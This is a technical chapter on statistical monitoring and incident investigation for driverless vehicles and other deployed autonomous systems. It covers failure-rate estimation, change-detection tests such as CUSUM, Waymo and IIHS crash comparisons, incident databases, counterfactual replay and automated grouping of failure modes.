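Such mistakes can spoil a monitor's calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on 100 supposedly successful runs and allow a 5% false alarm rate, which sets the threshold at the 96th smallest score. If five of the runs are really failures and have the five highest scores, the threshold equals the lowest score among those failures. Real successes will then rarely raise an alarm, so the monitor will seem to work unusually well, but it will miss any failure with a lower score. A person who checked video of the highest-scoring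 calibration runs would catch this error before the monitor enters service.

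## Measuring failure rates across a fleet and detecting change

A monitor checks one run at a time, but some failures stand out only when an operator counts them across a fleet. Evidence also accumulates quickly when many cars run the same software. NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars in October 2025, so a week of service gave the company as much experience as a single car would collect in 38 years.

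### From counts to a rate

A failure rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

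Chance affects any such count, so the rate needs a confidence interval. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which the chance of 64 or more crashes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of 64 or fewer is 2.5%. Here the interval is 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles.

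The confidence interval is very wide when there are few events. Waymo's cars had two of the 64 crashes in Austin, where they had driven only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Their rate was 3.6 crashes per million miles, with an interval from 0.4 to 13. The rate for human drivers in Austin was 3.48, which falls within that interval, so the data can't show which was safer. If there are no events, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate.

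The Poisson model suits failures per mile or per hour. For systems that work in separate attempts, such as a robot arm, engineers instead estimate the probability of failure per attempt. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that this choice also determines what data to collect. Either way, the interval around the estimate is too narrow if failures come in clusters but are counted as independent, as when one flood causes ten cars to fail.

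### Splitting the rate by context and version

A fleet-wide failure rate shifts with the mix of contexts and software versions, so operators need a separate rate for each combination, but splitting the data soon leaves too few events in each group. Five cities, four kinds of weather and five releases make 100 combinations. If each of 64 crashes were equally likely to fall in any combination, about half the combinations would have none.

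Insurers have long dealt with this problem by credibility weighting, which blends a group's own record with the overall average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, where Z = E / (E + K)

E is the exposure in the context, and K is the exposure at which the context's own record gets half the weight. K is small if contexts really differ a lot, and large if most of the variation is noise. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026. K was about 56 million miles.

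| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Jang also fitted models with separate effects for cities and software versions. These models predicted one city's crashes from the other three cities' data far better than a single overall rate did. Giving more weight to cities with similar roads brought no clear benefit, but Jang calculated that reliably detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities.

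Blending reduces noise, but it can hide a dangerous context. If Austin's true rate were 10.15, the blended estimate would be 40% too low. An operator should keep the unblended rate alongside the blended estimate and investigate when the unblended rate is high.

### Estimating exposure from incomplete data

US companies must report driverless crashes to NHTSA, but not miles driven. Jang therefore estimated mileage by interpolating between Waymo's published totals, then dividing the miles among cities by their share of all Waymo driving up to December 2025. This method underestimates mileage where a service is growing fast. Jang's figure for Austin, 7.3 million miles in the eleven months to April, is almost certainly too low and the resulting crash rate too high, because Waymo's later totals imply about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone. Los Angeles has the same problem,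 so part of the difference in crash rates between cities comes from the mileage estimate.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose grading such estimates by their evidence, with direct measurement ranked highest, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. Otherwise, the analyst states an uncertainty factor u, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u.

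Suppose reported failures triple in a year while estimated mileage doubles, and each year's mileage estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. The failure rate appears to have risen by 50%. But if the errors in the two mileage estimates are independent, mileage could have grown to anywhere from 1.1 to 3.5 times its old value, so the new failure rate could be anywhere from 15% lower than the old one to 2.7 times as high. An error that affects both years equally would cancel out, which is why trends are often more reliable than absolute rates.

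Incident counts are a poor substitute for failure rates because they don't account for exposure, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile fell. Counts based on news reports also agreed with California's official collision reports barely more often than expected by chance.

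### CUBICS: estimating reliability when the context is uncertain

A car may not know for certain which context it is in. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for estimating the reliability of one learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, in these conditions:

1. Engineers choose context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and list every combination as a separate situation. Three dimensions with two values each give eight situations.
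2. For each situation, they enter any evidence they already have from tests or expert judgement.
3. During operation, each new case supplies two inputs: whether the component succeeded, and how probable each situation was at the time.
4. The method divides the result between the situations. If the car was 80% likely to be in the dry and 20% likely to be in rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the dry count and 0.2 to the rain count.
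5. With r successes and s failures in a situation, and no earlier evidence, the estimated probability of success is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A separate uncertainty score, 2/(r + s + 2), falls from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates.
6. The output is an estimate for every situation, plus an overall estimate that weights each one by how often it occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cases, the estimates approached the true failure rates and stayed more uncertain for the rarer situations. The researchers then tested an object detector on photographs from a public driving data set. These are some of the results for detecting people:

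| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated probability of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate looks precise but hides how poorly the system performed in fog. The fog result is based on only 22 people, and the method treats them as independent trials even though some may have appeared in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting operation in such conditions or collecting more data there first. Their overall estimate for people was also 0.65, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate because it accounted for the limited evidence from rare situations.

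Neither test shows how well the method divides results between situations, because the simulation supplied the true situation and the photographs came with labels. Dividing results can make failure rates in different situations look closer than they are. Suppose a component fails in 1% of dry cases and 20% of rainy ones, both are equally common, and the car always assigns the correct situation a probability of 80%. The method would then estimate 4.8% for dry conditions and 16.2% for rain. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic in a similar way.

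The number of situations also grows quickly as dimensions are added. Ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have almost no data. The method never discounts old evidence, so an operator would have to reset or reduce the counts after an update. And someone has to establish whether the component was right, which is much harder on the road than with labelled photographs.

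### Detecting a change with CUSUM

Operators also need to notice when a rate rises. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that increases when there are more events than expected:

score(t) = max(0, score(t − 1) + events(t) − k)

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the normal number of events per week and λ₁ is the higher number that the operator wants to detect. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay a later alarm.

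Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and normally has one event per million miles, or two a week. To detect a doubling, the operator sets k to 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. At the normal rate, the score tends to fall by 0.9 a week and stays near zero. If the rate doubles to four a week, the score gains about 1.1 a week and crosses a threshold of 5 in about five weeks. In this invented example, the rate doubles after week 3:

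| Week | Events | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

If the rate never changes, this test raises a false alarm about once every three and a half years on average. That is tolerable for one test, but an operator who runs 1,000 of them, for different failure modes and contexts, would get about five false alarms a week and would need higher thresholds.

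The expected count has to be based on the fleet's actual driving. If mileage grows by 50%, λ₀ and λ₁ should also grow by 50%, or the test will raise false alarms just because the fleet is driving more. The operator can also calculate λ₀ from the miles driven in each context, so that a wet season alone does not raise an alarm.

Rare events are much harder to track. An event that happens once per 100 million miles occurs about once in 50 weeks in this fleet. If its rate doubled, the score would rise by only 0.011 a week and take more than eight years to reach 5. A lower threshold would shorten the wait, but the operator would still need several events, which would come about 25 weeks apart even at the doubled rate. A larger fleet would shorten these times in proportion to its mileage. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, which would halve them.

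### Why repeated significance tests fail

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. An operator who tests each week's new data separately runs 52 tests a year, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the operator instead tests all the data collected so far each week, the tests share data, so the probability grows more slowly, but it keeps growing.

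*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in systems where one AI model grades another's output. A significance test on a moving window of recent data raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one data set and 67% from another. A calibrated method related to CUSUM limited false alarms to 8% and 3% of streams, but it detected a subtle change in only 8% and 40%. The study's anytime-valid test also controlled false alarms and detected the changes more reliably.

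An anytime-valid test lets the operator look at the data as often as they like and stop whenever they want. One version calculates how much more probable the observed events are at a raised rate than at the normal one. For a doubling, this ratio is

ratio = 2^N × e^(−M)

where N is the number of events so far and M is the number expected at the normal rate. If the rate has not risen, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a ratio of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being raised falsely.

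In weeks 4 to 8 of the example, there were 20 events when 10 were expected, so a test that began in week 4 would reach a ratio of 48. A test that began in week 1 would reach only 7.6, because the quiet weeks at the start were evidence against a doubling. CUSUM avoids this delay by restarting whenever the ratio falls below 1. Its score is the logarithm of the same ratio on a different scale. Because it can restart without limit, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator can control only the average time between false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring credit-risk models, also uses restarts. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops change detectors from ratios of this kind.

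An operator rarely knows in advance how much a rate might rise, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages the ratio over many possible raised rates. Its test counts failures per task and does not require independent tasks. The false alarm limit holds as long as the chance of failure on each task, given everything that happened before, stays at or below the reference rate. The operator still has to set that rate correctly, and after only a few months of service, uncertainty about the normal rate can be larger than the change the operator wants to detect.

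### Near misses and hard braking

Operators can detect changes sooner by counting events that tend to accompany crashes but happen more often. Traffic engineers have counted near misses for decades, and modern cars can record hard braking automatically.

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google Research, compared hard braking by cars connected to Android Auto with police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. About 18 times as many stretches had recorded hard braking as had recorded crashes. Stretches with more hard braking per mile also had higher crash rates, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as road type, ramps and number of lanes. At one busy freeway merge in California, with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway.

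*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), a smaller study, found a strong correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights.

This is good evidence that hard braking identifies dangerous places for human drivers, but weaker evidence that a change in hard braking after a software update means a change in crashes. The statistical effect in California was less than a tenth as large as in Virginia, so a conversion from braking to crashes based on one state's figures would not hold in the other. The study also compared braking data from a recent month with crashes from the previous ten years, so it could only capture lasting features of a road.

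The relationship between near misses and crashes can itself change with the software:

crash rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that end in a crash

If an update halves near misses but triples the share that end in a crash, the crash rate rises by 50%. Counts of hard braking also miss cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian and so doesn't brake at all. An operator can use these counts to decide what to investigate, but should check against actual crashes whether they still predict the crash rate for new software.

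### How driverless and human crash rates compare

*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports Waymo's newest safety figures, released in September 2026. They cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares this record with human driving on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

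| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected at the human rate (approx.) | Reduction | 95% interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo published. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate, and they include only chance variation. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its staff have described the methods in peer-reviewed papers.

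The IIHS study is more independent, though it also had to use Waymo's mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

Neither comparison settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have had only about one.

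### Objections to the comparison

Companies that operate driverless vehicles report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of human crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 driverless-vehicle crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. Their ratings are subjective, but police records support them, since the police were involved in 68% of the crashes rated as clearly reportable and 16% of those rejected.

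Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Another objection is that the average human driver sets a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this point in its coverage of the IIHS results. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing actual human driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a stricter baseline. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. The IIHS researchers consider both baselines legitimate, but add that beating the average human does not by itself make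 a system safe.

Location also matters. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas IIHS uses the whole urban area. The IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. Differences in police reporting may explain some of this gap. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped, so the results may not apply to other roads.

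Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all US driverless operators and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in injury rate per crash between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deployed an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong defense of the overall result, but it doesn't remove the bias from the injury figures.

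Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other companies. Jang's study instead uses the number of times cars are struck from behind as a stand-in for mileage, assuming the two are roughly proportional. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking car 0.12 times for every time they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. Excluding the dominant operator gave a similar ratio, 0.14, but a wider interval, from 0 to 0.45.

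This ratio would look too favourable if driverless cars caused other vehicles to hit them by braking abruptly. It also can't measure overall danger, since a company's ratio would be the same if its cars both struck others and were struck ten times as often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that current federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. It calls for companies to report miles every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

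### How a good average can hide a serious failure mode

Waymo's injury-crash reduction has stayed at 82% in its last three updates, including the June update covering 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). These figures combine all software versions and all miles since the service began, because Waymo says splitting the data would reduce statistical power. But a cumulative average reacts slowly to change. If the injury-crash rate had doubled during the 51 million miles added since March, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

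The average also combines very different kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected from the human rate, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. A new failure mode that injured a child once per 50 million miles would raise the total from 0.67 to 0.69 injury crashes per million miles, which is well within normal variation.

Some failure modes, such as Waymo's failure around school buses, don't appear in crash statistics. NHTSA began investigating the school bus failure after a media report of a single incident, and judged that earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven.

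For a failure such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, the right measure of exposure is the number of stopped school buses the cars encounter. Suppose a fleet encounters 5,000 a week and illegally passes five of them. If an update raises this to 50, the rate per encounter rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the operator can see the change within a week, even though the crash rate per million miles may not have changed.

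## Finding and explaining new failure modes from incidents

An operator can only count how often its cars pass stopped school buses after someone has noticed that they do. Engineers usually discover such failure modes through individual incidents.

Suppose a driverless delivery van is travelling at 50 km/h behind a truck. A poster on the back of the truck includes a picture of a 20 km/h speed-limit sign. The van brakes hard to 20 km/h, and the driver behind has to swerve. There is no collision, and the van completes its deliveries. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar incident on a real road, in which a Tesla braked for a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard.

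### Recording the event

Vehicles produce too much sensor data to keep it all. They can hold the latest data temporarily and save it permanently only when something triggers a recording. For the van, the trigger might be braking harder than a set limit.

The recording has to start well before the trigger, because the van misread the poster before it braked. It should also continue afterwards to show what happened to the car behind. Feng and colleagues kept the last 30 seconds before each simulated accident, which took about 30 megabytes. That is long enough for most driving decisions, but it would miss an earlier cause, such as a faulty map update that morning. The log therefore also has to include the software and map versions and the settings in use.

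Other triggers can catch failures that don't involve hard braking. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company uses an AI model called the Critic to look for undesirable driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week, other software sorts the events it flags, and engineers focus on the most complex ones.

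Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company derives its driving software, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model. The three could therefore share a blind spot, even though Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". If the van's operator used such a design, the critic might also misclassify the poster as a real sign and rate the van's slowing down as correct.

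### What each source of incidents misses

Operators also learn of incidents from people and organisations outside the company. Waymo (2020) described a programme that collects safety concerns from employees, riders and the public. Each source has different gaps:

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own triggers | Events that match a rule or that a trained model recognises | Behaviour that the rule or model treats as normal |
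| Remote-assistance requests | Situations in which the system is unsure | Mistakes it makes confidently |
| Complaints | Discomfort, blocked roads and odd behaviour | Failures with no witness, or none who reports them |
| Police citations | Clear traffic violations | Violations that no officer or enforcement camera sees |
| Outside cameras | Objects and events that the car's own sensors missed | What the software was doing, and places without cameras |
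| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal definition, usually crashes | Dangerous behaviour without a crash |
| Public databases | Serious or unusual events at many companies | Minor events and those that attract no publicity |

The van would not have requested remote assistance, because its software registered no uncertainty about the sign. Even when a vehicle does request help, the remote worker may not determine what it does next. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Waymo's software stays in control after a remote worker answers and does not rely solely on that answer. To explain what went wrong, investigators therefore need to know what the vehicle requested, what the worker replied and what the vehicle did next.

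An operator can use two sources to estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose that in one month, triggers find 60 cases of needless braking and complaints reveal 20, of which 15 are also among the 60. The triggers caught 75% of the cases that people complained about. If they caught the same share of all cases, then

estimated total = 60 × 20 / 15 = 80

Together, the two sources found 65 different cases, so about 15 are still unknown. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease have gone unreported. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same conspicuous cases, such as those with the hardest braking.

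### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection based largely on media coverage. In October 2025 it held 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used a language model to code every incident with two sets of categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One set covers the cause, including whether it was a person or an AI system, and the other covers the type of risk.

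The researchers treated incidents like cases of a disease, because health agencies also have to act on late and incomplete reports. They tried to correct the incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. They then assigned each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

Driverless cars made a good test because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. The database contained 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports took an average of 170 days to appear. In the period both sources covered, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

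The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to just 0.20. They put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, this gives

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

California's reports also showed five points at which the level of collisions changed, only two of which appeared in the database.

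The researchers warn that incident counts without exposure data do not measure risk, and their own results illustrate this. They define "rapid expansion" as incidents growing faster than use of the technology, and their method put driverless cars in this phase in February 2025. Yet they attribute the classification to the growing number of cars on the road. Their mileage data covered only four years, and the fall in incidents per mile over that period could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers had to estimate use from the number of stars software projects had received on GitHub.

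The team concludes that experts need to interpret the data, and tried this themselves. They used the database's reports to identify two turning points, the robotaxi company Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This is a weak test of expert judgement because they had already analysed California's official record.

A public database is more useful for discovering failure modes than for measuring how common they are. If another company's vehicle has braked for a picture of a sign, the van's engineers can test for the same problem. To make reports more complete and easier to compare, the researchers propose shared categories, details of the system and its use, and deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, because companies may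 fear that reporting one will count against them.

### Testing the cause by replay

The poster is so far only a suspect. Engineers can test it with counterfactual replay, in which they recreate the event in a simulator, change one factor and see whether the failure still happens. Feng and colleagues automated this process. In one of their cases, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped without warning in a roundabout. Their method has four steps:

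1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
2. Leave the software alone and search for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. Removing a red truck ahead kept the car moving, so the truck was the trigger.
3. Compare the messages that the software's modules exchange in the two runs, and find the module that first behaves differently.
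4. Put the truck back and search that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The car must behave as before until just before the accident, because otherwise the search could succeed by never letting the car move.

The truck looked somewhat like a red light, so LAV's camera network put the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2. The software braked whenever this probability exceeded 0.1, so the car stopped. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, while raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

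Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and it found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. The other two types arose because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. Comparing the modules' messages was essential because the larger of the two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo, has 1,114 settings, and a search through all modules found nothing in 12 hours.

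A setting that prevents an accident isn't necessarily its cause. In another case, LAV stopped because it was responding to the wrong traffic light, and the method raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through a real red light whenever the network's confidence was below 90%. The changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further simulations, but those simulations varied only slightly from the recorded runs. Feng and colleagues say a person still has to work out why the accident happened, and that their method can help tune settings but not fix them. If a single neural network does all the driving, the method can identify only the outside trigger.

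*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) takes a similar approach to ordinary driving. It removes each object from a simulated scene in turn and measures that object's influence by the change in the car's driving. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the idea to software agents by rerunning a single step and measuring how the outcomes change.

Engineers could replay the van's braking event in simulation with the poster, without it, and with a 40 km/h sign on the poster. If the van slows to 40 km/h in the last case, it is almost certainly responding to what the poster shows. They should run each version many times, because results vary between runs. If the van brakes in 19 of 20 runs with the poster and 1 of 20 without it, the poster raises the probability of braking by about 90 percentage points.

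Engineers who change one factor at a time can miss a cause when another factor would produce the same failure. If the map also contained a false 20 km/h limit, the van would brake even without the poster, and the engineers might wrongly rule the poster out.

### When the recorded traffic cannot react

A replay becomes less realistic as soon as the vehicle behaves differently from the recording. If the vehicle braked in the recording but doesn't in the replay, the car behind it still swerves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AETHER* by running four driving models through 656 pairs of simulated episodes. In each pair, the traffic repeated its recorded movements in one episode and reacted to the vehicle in the other.

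With recorded traffic, the models had 195 collisions that were not their fault. Nearly all happened because a recorded vehicle rear-ended the model's car, which was no longer where it had been in the recording. With reactive traffic, there were 9 such collisions. The number of collisions that were the models' fault did not change significantly (113 and 139). An engineer who relied on recorded traffic would have investigated many failures that the simulator had created. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) builds simulations from crashes, and these have the same weakness because the other vehicle follows a predetermined path.

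Reactive traffic solves only part of the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether the simulated drivers in *AETHER* react as real ones would. The simulated camera images also get worse as the car moves away from its recorded path, so the software marks each moment as trustworthy or not. With reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at moments marked trustworthy. When the researchers reran episodes without changing anything, the collision outcome changed in about 5% to 6% of them.

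Replay can also reveal failures that a person prevented. In a study of its test driving in 2019 and part of 2020, Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Eighteen actually happened, and Waymo predicted the other 29 by simulating what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over.

### Searching for similar events

Engineers next look for other cases in the fleet's records. Searching for hard braking would miss vans that were already driving slowly, so it is better to search for moments when the software lowered the speed limit but the map showed no change. Searching records from earlier software versions can show when the problem began.

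Suppose this search finds 15 events, and 12 of them involve a picture of a sign. To interpret that number, the engineers need to know how common such pictures are. If they appear in only 1% of randomly chosen recordings of vans behind trucks, the link is strong. Perhaps 12 of the 15 events also happened on dry roads, but if 80% of all driving is on dry roads, 12 is the number expected by chance.

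A condition can be strongly linked to a failure without causing it. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, give the example of an underwater robot whose sensor always fails partway through a dive. The failure seems to depend on depth, but someone may have set the sensor to switch off after a certain time. Replaying the dive with only the depth changed would distinguish between the two explanations.

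### Two ways to classify the same incident

Thierauf and Scheutz developed a classification scheme from reports on 445 deployments of Sentry, a robot that explores the deep sea. Something departed from the plan in 43% of the deployments, but the operators had to abort only 5.4%. The scheme describes each failure in three parts:

- The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a person.
- The condition links the failure to a state of the robot or its surroundings. It covers whether the failure is constant or intermittent, whether it comes before, during or after that state, and whether the state causes it or merely accompanies it.
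- The effect is abortive if the mission ends, deviative if the robot departs from its expected behaviour, and degradative if the robot's condition gets worse without a visible change in behaviour.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, applied the scheme to the written reports. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the rest. Many disagreements were about what counts as a failure, with GPT-4o reporting a failure where Claude classified the mission as successful despite a problem. The researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that both models made would have remained.

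Campean and colleagues classify failures of individual components by extending the car makers' list of failure modes to account for the kind of output a component produces. In their example, a sign reader sends a car's speed control the next speed limit and the distance to where it begins. The limit is one of a fixed set of values, so it can be wrong but not excessive. The distance is continuous, so the sign reader can overestimate it even when the limit is correct. If a component receives a wrong input, they attribute the failure to the component that supplied it.

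The two schemes describe the van's failure differently:

| | Robot-mission scheme | Component scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Where the failure lies | Software | Sign reader, because the speed control did what it was told |
| Type of failure | Constant while the picture is visible | Unintended function, because there was no sign to report |
| Link to the poster | Causal, according to the replay | Outside the classification |
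| Result | Deviative, because the van finished its deliveries | Wrong input to the speed control |

The component scheme is more useful to the engineer who has to repair the van, while the mission scheme also includes the circumstances of the failure. Neither covers the danger to the driver behind. Thierauf and Scheutz judge severity by how much a failure affects the robot's task, so a near-collision gets the same label as a harmless detour. The severity entry in the failure profile therefore has to cover the danger to the other driver.

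A complete entry should let someone who has never seen the van recognise the failure mode and distinguish it from similar ones:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Braking for a pictured speed-limit sign |
| Triggering condition | The front camera sees a picture of a sign with a limit below the van's speed |
| Similar failures to exclude | Misreading a real sign; following an outdated map |
| Evidence | 12 recorded events; the van rarely brakes in replays without the poster |
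| Estimated rate | 12 in about 300 encounters with pictured signs (4%) |
| Severity | No injuries so far; risk of a rear-end collision |
| Software | First seen in version 8.2 |

### Grouping failures automatically

A large fleet may record more incidents than people can read. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a way to sort them with AI models, without a prepared list of failure modes. The software selects images from before, during and after each failure, leaving out near-duplicates, and a vision-language model suggests a cause. A language model groups the suggested causes several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list. Each group gets a name, a description, keywords and a frequency. The language model then assigns every incident to the groups that fit it and flags any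 that fit none, which may be new failure modes.

The researchers tested this on videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight failure modes. The method's groups covered all eight. It assigned incidents to groups with an F1 score of 85.5%, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed assignments. Matching incidents to groups by the similarity of their wording scored 32.4%.

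The explanations were less reliable. Another AI model compared them with the experts' explanations and judged 76% correct for 100 simulated videos and 57% correct for 30 real ones. A wrong explanation puts the incident in the wrong group, even if the sorting step works correctly. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The other models tested scored between 10% and 46% on the simulated videos. Because scores varied so much between models, a newer one might do considerably better.

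Even imperfect groups can help engineers decide where to look. When Gupta and colleagues collected extra training data in the kinds of places where an indoor robot had tended to crash, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same amount of data evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. Gupta and colleagues warn that the models can give plausible but incorrect explanations, and suggest checking causes in simulation. If a language model proposed that the poster caused the braking, engineers could test this by replay.

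### Hindsight and causes inside the organisation

People who know how an incident ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Once reviewers have seen the car behind the van swerve, the poster may look like a hazard anyone should have foreseen. One precaution is to show some reviewers the recording only up to the moment of braking, mixed with recordings of uneventful drives, and ask them what they expect to happen.

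Language models can have a similar problem if their instructions reveal too much. *CorrectAD* (2025) asks a model whether the foreground, background or weather caused a collision, and requests a confidence score. But the instructions begin by telling the model that the car's path planning failed, which could make it less likely to consider other explanations, such as a reckless driver in another car.

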